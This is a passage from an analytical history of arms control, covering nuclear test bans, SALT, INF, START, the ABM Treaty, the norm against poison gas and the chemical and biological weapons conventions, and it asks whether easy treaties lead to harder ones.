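The Partial Test Ban required more than these treaties did, because both superpowers had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until a few months before they signed it. By 1959 radioactive fallout had reached wheat and milk in the northern United States. Diplomats began negotiating a ban on all tests in 1958, and the superpowers stopped testing for almost three years during the talks.

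The talks stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake to distant instruments, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leaders feared spying. The JFK Library adds that inspectors might have discovered how greatly the Soviet Union had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver. Coe and Vaynman describe this obstacle, in which an inspection that proves compliance also exposes weakness.

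In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more, and by July he had withdrawn the offer. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty ended the argument, because each side could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water without entering the other's territory. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

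President Kennedy told Americans that the Limited Test Ban Treaty was "an important first step". Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he won the support of the military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States began a new series of tests in Nevada within a week of signing the treaty.

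Frank Barnaby, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted the known tests before and after the treaty. His figures appeared in *The Test Ban Treaty*, a 1973 tenth-anniversary collection from the International Atomic Energy Agency that also included an essay by Delcoigne.

| Known nuclear tests | In the atmosphere | Underground or under water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
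| All countries, July 1945 to 4 August 1963 | 379 | 120 | 499 |
| All countries, 5 August 1963 to 1 July 1973 | 43 | 394 | 437 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, before | 375 | 116 | 491 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, after | 0 | 384 | 384 |

The three countries that negotiated the treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China, which never joined, carried out all 43 later atmospheric tests. But the three negotiating countries more than tripled their total number of underground tests in ten years.

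Their overall pace seems to have risen from about 27 tests a year before the treaty to 39 afterwards. Much of this apparent rise is due to a slow start, with only 51 tests carried out by the end of 1954. From 1955 until the treaty they averaged about 51 a year, even with the long pause. These counts are also incomplete. Barnaby knew of 133 tests in 1962, while Kimball and Boese give 178. The treaty probably moved testing underground without greatly changing the amount of testing.

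Moving to underground testing was probably harder for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Only 3 of the 164 known Soviet tests before the treaty had been underground or under water, compared with 111 of the 304 American ones, and the Soviet Union did not resume testing until March 1964. But Barnaby judged that both sides gave up considerably less because they could still test underground. He found that the treaty had not visibly slowed the arms race, except by restricting work on very large bombs of doubtful military use.

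### Did the test ban delay a full ban?

The test ban moved testing from the air to underground sites. It may also have reduced the pressure for a full ban. Kimball and Boese think it did, because it removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, and people could no longer point to radioactive milk.

A full test ban was probably out of reach in July 1963. At his first meeting with the American and British negotiators, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. The Americans also tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have been needed for any talks on underground tests, but none answered.

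Displacement is more plausible in the years that followed. The treaty committed the three governments to seek an end to all tests, but Barnaby found that they held no substantial negotiations on underground testing in the next ten years. Verification remained the official obstacle even though seismologists had become much better at detecting explosions. Myrdal persuaded the Swedish government to pay for a seismic station at Hagfors. According to her *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982), the station could monitor even the smallest underground tests, and Sweden published the results.

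In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990. Governments adopted a full ban in 1996. By then computer simulations could provide some of the information that tests had, so governments gave up less by agreeing to stop. The US Senate rejected the ban in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Its text came 33 years after the partial test ban of 1963, which is too long a gap for the earlier treaty to have done much to bring it about.

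### Did the test ban help later treaties?

Philip Farley, a former deputy director of the American arms control agency, credited the test ban with helping to bring about six later agreements, from the Outer Space Treaty to SALT, though he had a professional interest in thinking so. Barnaby doubted that without the test ban governments would have negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. His view carries more weight than Farley's because he was much less impressed by the test ban.

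Some of the wording in later treaties can be traced to the test ban. The parties to the test ban promised not to encourage or take part in anyone else's tests, and Delcoigne sees the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a stronger version of that promise. The test ban also let a country leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Later treaties reused this clause with somewhat stricter conditions.

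The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the superpowers. In 1967 Myrdal listed four measures under discussion in Geneva: the non-proliferation treaty, a full test ban, an end to producing nuclear material for weapons, and a halt to building up missiles and missile defences. She pointed out that the nuclear powers were actively promoting only the treaty, which was also the only measure that required no sacrifice from them. The superpowers signed it the next year, and in 1972 they limited missile defences and some launchers. The full test ban is still not in force, and governments have never agreed to stop producing nuclear material for weapons. This order is roughly what one would expect if the superpowers simply chose the measures that required the least sacrifice.

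The Cuban missile crisis further complicates the causal claim. It frightened both governments, and they first responded by agreeing in June 1963, before the test ban, to set up a direct communications link, the "hot line". Better relations after the crisis could also have produced the later treaties.

Michael Wright, a British delegate to the test ban talks, concluded that the Cuban missile crisis had supplied the final push, but that negotiators could use the opportunity only because they had already worked through the details. Myrdal also thought that governments banned tests after the crisis because a test ban happened to be the measure closest to ready. This is good evidence that preparation matters when governments suddenly become willing to act. But the preparation came from five years of failed negotiations over a demanding treaty, not from an earlier, less demanding agreement.

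### Myrdal's charge of false progress

By the mid-1970s Myrdal had become much harsher. In her 1976 book, *The Game of Disarmament*, she argued that the superpowers were running the arms race together at everyone else's expense. According to Kruzel's review, she charged that they had blocked real disarmament with half-measures that gave an "illusion of progress" while sustaining the competition.

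The size of the arsenals supported Myrdal's view. In her 1982 Nobel lecture, she said that experts usually estimated that about 400 long-range missiles were needed to deter an attack, and that the two superpowers had been able to devastate each other since about 1960. The superpowers kept adding weapons through every treaty of the next two decades.

Kruzel replied that Myrdal ignored the dilemmas of disarmament. For example, making war less destructive might make it more likely, and governments have to combine arms control with building weapons. This is a stronger objection to Myrdal's call for rapid disarmament than to her complaint about half-measures, because a government could accept Kruzel's whole argument and still use a weak treaty to quiet its critics.

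A better reply is that the weak treaties displaced nothing if the superpowers would have refused anything stronger, and that they still did some good. According to Delcoigne, radioactive strontium fallout in 1970 was 5 per cent of its 1963 level. Myrdal herself had called the test ban the greatest disarmament success so far, and had expected early measures to make the political climate more favourable for later ones.

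Her complaint is therefore convincing for some treaties and not others. The test ban relieved pressure from a large protest movement, and Kennedy's promise to the military chiefs tied it directly to more testing. The treaty on seabed weapons had much less public pressure to relieve.

### How deep the later treaties went

If practice made the superpowers more willing to give things up, each treaty should have gone somewhat further than the one before. Downs and colleagues found little sign of this in treaties up to 1979. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based launchers at about the existing number. The United States wasn't building any more, and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. The agreement also did little to stop either side from improving its missiles.

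The most important improvement was putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. SALT II required both sides to reduce their total number of launchers and bombers, but allowed them 40 per cent more land-based missiles of this kind by 1985 than they had at signing. Counting the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues quote another scholar's finding of a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and what both sides already planned to build.

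SALT may also have encouraged the shift from adding missiles to adding warheads, since a country that couldn't build new launchers could still put more warheads on its existing missiles. But the shift had already begun in 1970, two years before the first agreement, when the United States started deploying missiles with multiple warheads.

Then the treaties suddenly began to require much more restraint. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, 2,692 in all, more than two thirds of them Soviet. START I cut warheads by about 40 per cent and delivery vehicles by less. Both treaties came as the Cold War was ending.

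Downs and colleagues doubt that even these treaties were as deep as they look, because the baseline would be the conduct of the government that had built the Soviet arsenal, and that government was disappearing. They compare using this baseline to measuring NATO's achievement by the difference between Germany's behaviour during the Second World War and after it. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing START I, and its successors would have struggled to pay for the old arsenal in any case. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues more broadly that good political relations produce arms control, not the other way round.

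The jump is evidence against the idea that agreements requiring little sacrifice gradually make governments more willing to accept ones requiring more. Two decades of treaties had not done so by 1979. The jump is compatible with the more modest idea that earlier agreements build capacity that goes unused until political leaders want it. The history of verification is the easiest way to judge how much of the capacity behind the INF Treaty and START came from earlier agreements.

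### From Antarctic stations to missile factories

The Soviet Union agreed in 1959 that foreign inspectors could enter its Antarctic stations at any time. In 1963, the first time this precedent could have helped, the Soviet Union refused to allow any inspections on its own territory. It had no military secrets in Antarctica, so letting inspectors in there required no trust, and doing so does not seem to have created any.

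Satellites did more to make arms limits verifiable. From 1960 the United States could photograph Soviet missile bases from orbit, and the Soviet Union soon had satellites of its own. The SALT negotiators limited things that could be counted in satellite photographs, such as missile silos and submarines. The photographs could not reliably show how many warheads were inside a missile, which is one reason the early limits applied to launchers. Intelligence agencies had built the satellites for their own purposes, so this means of verification did not come from the Antarctic Treaty or the test ban.

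In the SALT agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, which made satellites more useful for verification. The agreements also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met in private to discuss suspected violations. In the 1970s the United States complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar during missile-defence tests, and the activity soon stopped.

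Critics thought the commission achieved too little. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* described signs that the Soviet Union was developing ways to hinder American monitoring. In February 1978 the American arms control agency sent the Senate a summary of the alleged violations, meant to calm such fears. The critics' case grew stronger in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The commission discussed the radar for years without result. Soviet leaders admitted the violation only in 1989, when a reforming government wanted better relations with the West.

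The SALT talks also produced one of the clearest signs of gradual learning. In the first round, Soviet diplomats discussed their own forces using American figures, because their military would not release its own. In SALT II, the Soviet government handed over an official count of its launchers for the first time. Leonid Brezhnev was in charge throughout, so a change of leadership can't explain this new openness. The Soviets may have given up little, since American satellites had already counted the launchers. Even so, inspectors in later treaties relied on data exchanges, because they needed declared numbers to check.

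Inspections inside the Soviet Union began under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, his government let foreign officers inspect military exercises on Soviet territory. Under the INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, Americans could visit missile bases at short notice and watch missiles being destroyed. They also kept a permanent team outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while a Soviet team did the same in Utah.

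The Stockholm agreement may have helped lead to the INF Treaty, since it required less restraint and tested similar access for inspectors. But the INF Treaty followed only fifteen months later, and Gorbachev wanted both, which may explain why they came so close together. The clearest transfer was from the INF Treaty to START. Inspectors with INF experience went on to inspect under START, and the monitoring at Votkinsk continued. The superpowers also signed an agreement in September 1989 to try out START's verification methods, almost two years before the treaty was ready.

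Satellites were therefore the main reason SALT was possible, and Soviet political change was the main reason inspectors were let in. Negotiators did learn how to define and count weapons, exchange data, and argue about violations in private, which probably made START quicker to write and easier to run. But they learned these skills mainly from SALT and the INF Treaty, which dealt with weapons that both sides valued, and much less from the bans on weapons in Antarctica, in space and on the seabed.

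### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a more direct test because it restricted a technology that one party later wanted. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the talks that produced it began in November 1969 and aimed to limit both missile defences and offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and the parties reduced this to one site in 1974.

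Missile defence worked badly at the time. An attacker could overwhelm it with decoys or extra warheads, which cost less than interceptors. The interceptors also carried nuclear warheads whose explosions could blind the defender's own radar. The United States completed its one permitted site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. It gave up even the defences that the treaty allowed, so V in the condition V ≤ pR + B was close to zero.

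The treaty did not restrict laboratory research, and the US Army continued to pay for it. In 1979 the Army's missile-defence technology centre funded a Harvard symposium. Nacht wrote in his introduction to the proceedings that one aim was to assess how far the treaty constrained current and planned research. Seven years after the ban, people whose careers depended on missile defence were still looking for ways to continue developing it.

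In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop defences that included weapons in space. Two years later his administration announced a looser interpretation of the ABM Treaty that would allow such weapons to be tested. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Reagan as saying that the narrow interpretation "could interfere" with the programme as it progressed. He was acknowledging that the treaty was starting to restrict weapons his administration wanted.

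The treaty survived this attempt. Americans who had negotiated it publicly disputed the new interpretation, Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the old one, and the Clinton administration restored the narrow reading. The existing text and the people with a stake in it made the agreement harder to break. But the space weapons were far from working, so the government had not yet given up anything it could have had.

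President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he wanted a defence against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had tested a long-range rocket in 1998. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. He relied on the clause about "extraordinary events" and supreme interests. Negotiators had carried that clause over from the test ban, so the less demanding treaty supplied the legal means of leaving the more important one.

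Every part of the condition had changed in favour of withdrawal. V had risen, although tests of the new interceptors had mixed results. R had fallen because Russia could no longer afford a large missile defence of its own, so its promise not to build one was worth little. B turned out to be small. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake, but he signed another arms treaty with Bush three weeks before the withdrawal took effect.

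The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty set back arms control itself. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia had ratified it but tied it to the ABM Treaty, and Podvig (2000), in *START and the ABM Treaty*, already thought it very unlikely to enter into force. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II.

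*The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded at first because it served people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted a stable balance, and people who wanted an advantage for the United States. This helps explain why the treaty did not last. People who support a treaty because it serves their interests can abandon it when those interests change, however long they have kept it. Thirty years of compliance had not created a taboo against missile defence, and most Americans had probably never thought such defences wrong.

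### The treaties in late 2026

The early treaties that required little sacrifice, namely the Antarctic Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, are all still in force. None of the agreements that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals is still in force. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. START I expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, expired in February 2026.

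Part of this contrast comes from drafting, since the early bans have no end date and both START treaties had one. The later treaties also had results that outlasted them. Both sides destroyed all the missiles the INF Treaty covered and made the cuts START I required. Some cuts are easier to reverse, though, because warheads removed from missiles often go into storage. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) reports a Russian ambassador's claim that the United States has confirmed it is ready to put some of them back.

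In 2020, Brooks predicted in *The End of Arms Control?* that New START would probably expire without a replacement, because the United States and Russia distrusted each other and wanted different things in the next treaty. Their five decades of experience with treaties did not overcome these problems. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

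Russia had offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August there was no dialogue on the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Kremlin was still calling for talks to begin in late September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

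On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) describes a joint declaration at the end of a trip that had brought President Trump few tangible victories. The three leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no limits on weapons and no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American officials have accused China of resuming nuclear tests.

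China's president, Xi Jinping, left out his country's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which may mean China is slightly more open to negotiating. But Trump said the same morning that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own build-up, and that this was "a hard thing for me to do".

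## Chemical and biological weapons bans, 1899 to the present

People came to see poison gas as wrong, which they never did with missile defence, and the first ban on gas required almost no sacrifice. Seventy years later, Britain deliberately set up another easy first step by proposing to ban germ weapons before chemical ones. The history of gas tests whether an easy ban can create a taboo that restrains armies in a major war, and that of germ weapons tests whether an easy treaty helps governments reach a harder one.

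### A ban on shells that no army had

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such shells. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, explains that this made them fairly easy to ban, and that the delegates wanted some agreements to show for a grand conference. The American delegate Alfred Mahan still refused to agree, arguing that choking soldiers with gas was no crueller than torpedoing a ship and drowning its crew.

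The promise failed its first test in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Because they used cylinders rather than shells, Germany could argue that it had kept to the wording. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million more.

The political scientist Price thinks the declaration mattered anyway. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), he makes this argument and traces how the rule against gas grew out of accidents and power struggles as well as moral conviction. People judged most weapons by how armies used them, and were outraged only by attacks on civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked. But any use of gas was controversial, even against soldiers.

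Gas was not obviously worse than other weapons, so its cruelty alone can't explain why it was treated differently. Some soldiers remembered it with horror, others with indifference. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who had survived a gas attack, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Price attributes much of this treatment to the law that already existed when World War I began. Early signs of a stigma appeared at The Hague, where a member of the American delegation noticed a tendency "to attach odium" to its refusal to accept the gas ban.

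The same conference placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. This was another easy promise about a weapon that hardly existed. Several major powers refused to renew it in 1907, and by 1945 the bombing of cities was routine. An early ban is therefore not enough to create a taboo. The gas ban had no expiry date, and it could draw on a much older revulsion against poison, which the delegates at The Hague prohibited without real discussion. Bombers also turned out to be far more useful than gas. Price cites the lawyer M. W. Royse, who proposed in 1928 that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely governments are to restrict it. The fate of the balloon ban fits this rule, which is close to the easy-case view.

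### How the wording reached the Geneva Protocol

The strongest evidence for Price's argument is the series of documents between 1899 and 1925 that Jean Pascal Zanders traces in a chapter of *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025). The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, and its wording treated the use of gas as already illegal.

Military experts kept trying to have gas treated like any other weapon. When Britain asked the League of Nations' military advisers about gas in 1920, they replied that it was cruel but no crueller than some other methods of warfare, provided that armies used it only against combatants. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, experts from five naval powers concluded that the only practical limit was to ban gas attacks on cities, as governments might also do for high explosives.

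The American delegation rejected this conclusion. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a complete ban on the use of gas in war, citing Versailles and the Hague agreements. He wrote that civilised opinion had "justly condemned" gas and that most civilised powers had already prohibited it by treaty. France refused to ratify the Washington treaty over its submarine rules, so the treaty never came into force. But five Central American countries adopted a similar ban in 1923, and the American delegate Theodore Burton read out almost the same sentence as Root's at a 1925 arms trade conference in Geneva.

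Burton wanted to ban exports of gas for use in war. This would have left countries without a chemical industry unable to get a weapon that their neighbours could make. The conference instead agreed on a separate protocol against using gas. A Polish general, Kazimierz Sosnkowski, had it extended to bacteriological weapons.

Root's draft supports the stepping-stone view because he used the earlier, easier promise of 1899 to defeat advisers who wanted a weaker rule. Without that promise, governments would probably still have acted against gas after a war with a million gas casualties. However, they might well have chosen the advisers' rule, which protected cities but not soldiers.

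The Geneva Protocol was also fairly easy to accept. It let governments make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. These reservations turned the protocol into a no-first-use agreement, according to a history of the later biological treaty by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Japan ratified the protocol only in 1970, and the United States in 1975. By 1925, then, one undemanding promise had helped produce another that was broader but still let armies prepare for gas warfare.

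### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

The major powers entered the Second World War with stocks of poison gas, but almost none of them used it on the battlefield. Price attributes part of this restraint to the taboo against using it. The usual alternative explanations are that armies feared retaliation, that gas was a poor weapon, or that armies were not ready to use it. Comparing cases in which gas was tempting helps distinguish these explanations.

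| Situation | Could the other side reply with gas? | Was gas useful? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes | Italy used mustard gas, despite having ratified the protocol |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Yes | Japan used gas repeatedly |
| Britain expecting invasion, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Britain prepared to use gas on the beaches, but no invasion came |
| Germany facing the Normandy landings, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Germany did not use gas |
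| United States attacking Japanese-held islands, 1944–45 | Only weakly | Yes, against caves | The United States did not use gas |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Yes | Iraq used gas on a large scale |

Fear of retaliation is consistent with most of the cases in the table. Armies used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it and held back against those who could. Price accepts that this fear largely restrained Hitler. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had them too. Price objects that in scores of other wars, a country with chemical weapons did not use them against an opponent that had none. This is a fair objection, although in many of those wars gas may have offered no advantage.

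The Pacific campaign is the hardest case to explain by deterrence, because Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States. The American general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons" for attacking the caves where Japanese soldiers were sheltering. But President Roosevelt detested gas, and American planners also had practical worries, such as Japanese reprisals against Chinese civilians. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American restraint weakened, partly because wartime propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to the public. The war ended before it was clear whether the restraint would hold. This case suggests that moral aversion can restrain a powerful country, though the evidence depends heavily on Roosevelt's own aversion.

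Gas also had military drawbacks. The wind could blow it back, masks protected trained troops, and contaminated ground slowed an army's own advance. But military judgements of it were contradictory, and Price thinks it might have been decisive against the crowded beaches of Normandy. He adds that armies normally improve a weapon over time and find situations where it works well. The stigma interrupted this process for gas, so the ban may have caused some of its poor performance.

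The same reasoning applies to unreadiness. Another political scientist, Jeffrey Legro, explains the non-use of gas mainly by the habits of military organisations, whose way of fighting had little place for it. Price replies that Germany gave gas a low priority before the war at least partly because of legal restrictions. If so, the ban affected budgets and planning long before any commander had to decide whether to break it. In the condition V ≤ pR + B, it would have lowered V, the weapon's value in a crisis, as well as raising B, the penalty for using it. The German evidence somewhat supports the idea that a taboo can work through officials and procedures, though planners may also have neglected gas because they expected little from it.

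The absence of gas from the battlefields, whatever its cause, then strengthened the taboo. When American senators discussed Iraq's chemical attacks at a hearing in 1990, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used such weapons. According to Price, nobody there knew why he hadn't. Campaigners against landmines later drew on the stigma attached to gas. Fear of retaliation can thus produce a record of restraint that people later treat as a moral standard. Restraint can build on itself this way, but in this case it depended on luck. If Germany had invaded Britain in 1940, the British would probably have used gas first, and the record would look very different.

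### Britain's proposal to ban germs first

After 1945, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together for years without result. In July 1968 the British disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, told Parliament that these weapons should be a priority now that governments had finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Hansard, 1968). A month later Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, separately from chemical weapons.

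Mulley presented a draft treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969. Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records that he called it "a significant step" towards eliminating both chemical and biological weapons. In answers to other members of Parliament, he said governments would make faster progress by starting with biological weapons, because chemical weapons raised harder problems, such as whether to ban tear gas (Hansard, 1969). He argued that a new treaty was necessary because governments disagreed about what the Geneva Protocol covered and because it did not ban making or possessing the weapons. He also said that no advance inspection could guarantee that a country was not secretly producing either kind.

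It helped that few governments relied on germ weapons. Experts consulted by the League of Nations in the 1920s had struggled to see a military use for them, because an epidemic might cross borders and continue after the war. Britain had given up its offensive biological programme in the 1950s.

*Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright 1990) describes how the Soviet bloc and most non-aligned countries wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. They feared that a separate biological ban would displace a chemical one by removing much of the pressure for it. Their specific reason was that the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and denied that the Geneva Protocol covered them. A treaty that banned only biological weapons might suggest that chemical weapons were more acceptable.

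Critics also worried that Britain could weaken the protocol, because it had begun its campaign by pointing out the protocol's faults. A letter in the papers of the American biologist Matthew Meselson, sent from Britain's National Institute for Medical Research (1969), describes a meeting with the Foreign Office official who was drafting the treaty. The official agreed that the criticism had been a tactical mistake and that Britain should stress what the protocol had achieved. Supporters of a new agreement can damage an old taboo if they have to argue that the old rules were inadequate.

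### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. A six-month review had concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. On chemical weapons, Nixon promised only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first. It kept its chemical stockpile and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Wright notes that the only incapacitating chemical in the arsenal was expensive and unreliable, and suggests that Nixon partly satisfied his critics by giving up the weapons with the least military use.

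Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* reports that secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. It says Nixon sent other countries a misleading message that these weapons were not worth having, because he feared that poorer countries would use them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. In October 1969, Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, had similarly warned that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce the advantage the United States got from its nuclear and conventional forces.

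The renunciation illustrates why some countries lose more than others by giving up a weapon. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons lost little by giving up biological weapons, and it gained a great deal if weaker countries did the same. A weaker country might lose its only means of deterring a nuclear power. The decision therefore shows that a government can give up a deadly technology when it has a good substitute, but it is little evidence of whether a government would give up one that has no substitute.

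### The promise to continue with chemicals

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped persuade it. According to the 1971 Hansard, the new British minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that progress on biological weapons made the government hope for an agreement on chemical weapons too.

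In August 1971 the superpowers presented identical drafts that left out Britain's proposed explicit ban on use and its plan for the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints. CBW Events' catalogue of archived papers, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists newspaper reports that Britain refused to sponsor the draft and then tried to improve it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

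To address fears that the chemical ban would be forgotten, Article IX committed every member to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. Two weeks after the signing ceremony, a member of Parliament asked Godber why Britain objected to a Soviet draft chemical treaty modelled on the biological one. Godber replied that "the two matters are totally different" and that verification was essential for chemical weapons (Hansard, 1972).

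Three years earlier, Mulley had said that advance inspections could not guarantee compliance for either kind of weapon. Britain and the United States accepted this weakness for biological weapons because they thought they had little to lose, but refused to accept it for chemical weapons because an undetected Soviet stockpile might matter in a war in Europe. The biological weapons treaty was easy partly because it left out the inspections that a harder treaty would need, so it gave governments no practice with them.

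### What the biological treaty gave the chemical one

Governments kept the promise in Article IX, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union began direct talks on chemical weapons in 1976. By August 1979 they had broadly agreed on which chemicals to cover and how to check compliance, including some on-site inspection. The United States also made no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987. That pause began before the biological treaty, out of public anger over Vietnam and a nerve gas accident in Utah, so the treaty did not start it. Still, the talks and the pause are evidence against the fear that a ban on biological weapons would end serious interest in limiting chemical ones.

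The talks stalled when relations between the superpowers collapsed around 1980. Governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and signed it in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological treaty. By then Gorbachev had accepted intrusive inspections, which had begun under the INF Treaty. Iraq had killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with gas, which made the danger more obvious. The superpowers also wanted their ageing stocks less than they once had, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. Each of these changes made a chemical ban easier, and would have done so without the earlier ban on biological weapons.

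The chemical treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check declared stocks and factories. In 2023, members finished destroying their declared stocks. The United States alone spent tens of billions of dollars on the work, but that was the expense of safe disposal, not the value of having the weapons. The great powers had nuclear weapons and precise conventional ones, so they gave up much less than the tonnage suggests. The second treaty required far more than the first, but it was not a clear case of costly restraint for the countries that led the negotiations.

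Some wording passed from the biological treaty to the chemical one. The biological treaty bans all germs and toxins except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, because a list of banned agents would soon have gone out of date. The chemical treaty uses a similar rule, which is useful because many chemicals have both military and industrial uses. However, its drafters could probably have devised such a rule without the earlier treaty.

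Inspection methods were meant to pass in the opposite direction, from the harder chemical treaty to the easier biological one. The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* introduces a history of the later negotiations by Robert Mathews, who advised Australian delegations on both treaties from 1984 to 2017. It describes the chemical treaty's inspection rules as the intended "blueprint" for strengthening the biological treaty. The biological treaty may have helped the chemical one mainly as a warning, since several governments regretted its lack of verification as soon as the talks ended in 1971.

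### The Soviet germ programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for administering the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history around the time the treaty took effect. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the outbreak had come from military work.

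The earlier condition for keeping a ban assumed that the rival would notice a breach at once. If it notices only with probability d, a cheater risks losing the rival's restraint and paying the penalty only that often. A country then keeps the ban as long as

V ≤ d(pR + B)

In the earlier invented example, the rival's restraint is worth 6, confidence that the rival is complying is 100 per cent, and the penalty is 4. If cheating is always detected, the ban holds until the weapon is worth 10. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, it holds only until the weapon is worth 0.5. An unverified ban can therefore fail even for a weapon worth very little, and the violator still benefits from everyone else's restraint.

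Soviet scientists probably also thought germ weapons were becoming more valuable, because the first experiments in genetic engineering took place in the early 1970s. American officials had seen the same possibility, and when the Senate considered the treaty, Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, supported a ban partly because new biological discoveries might lead to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same scientific prospects under the same treaty but behaved in opposite ways, so the treaty did little to restrain a government that wanted the weapon.

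For most of two decades, outsiders found Soviet cheating hard to distinguish from compliance. Western governments had suspicions, especially after Sverdlovsk, but no right to inspect laboratories. A clean record was therefore weak evidence of good faith, as in the earlier trust calculation.

### The failed attempt to add inspections

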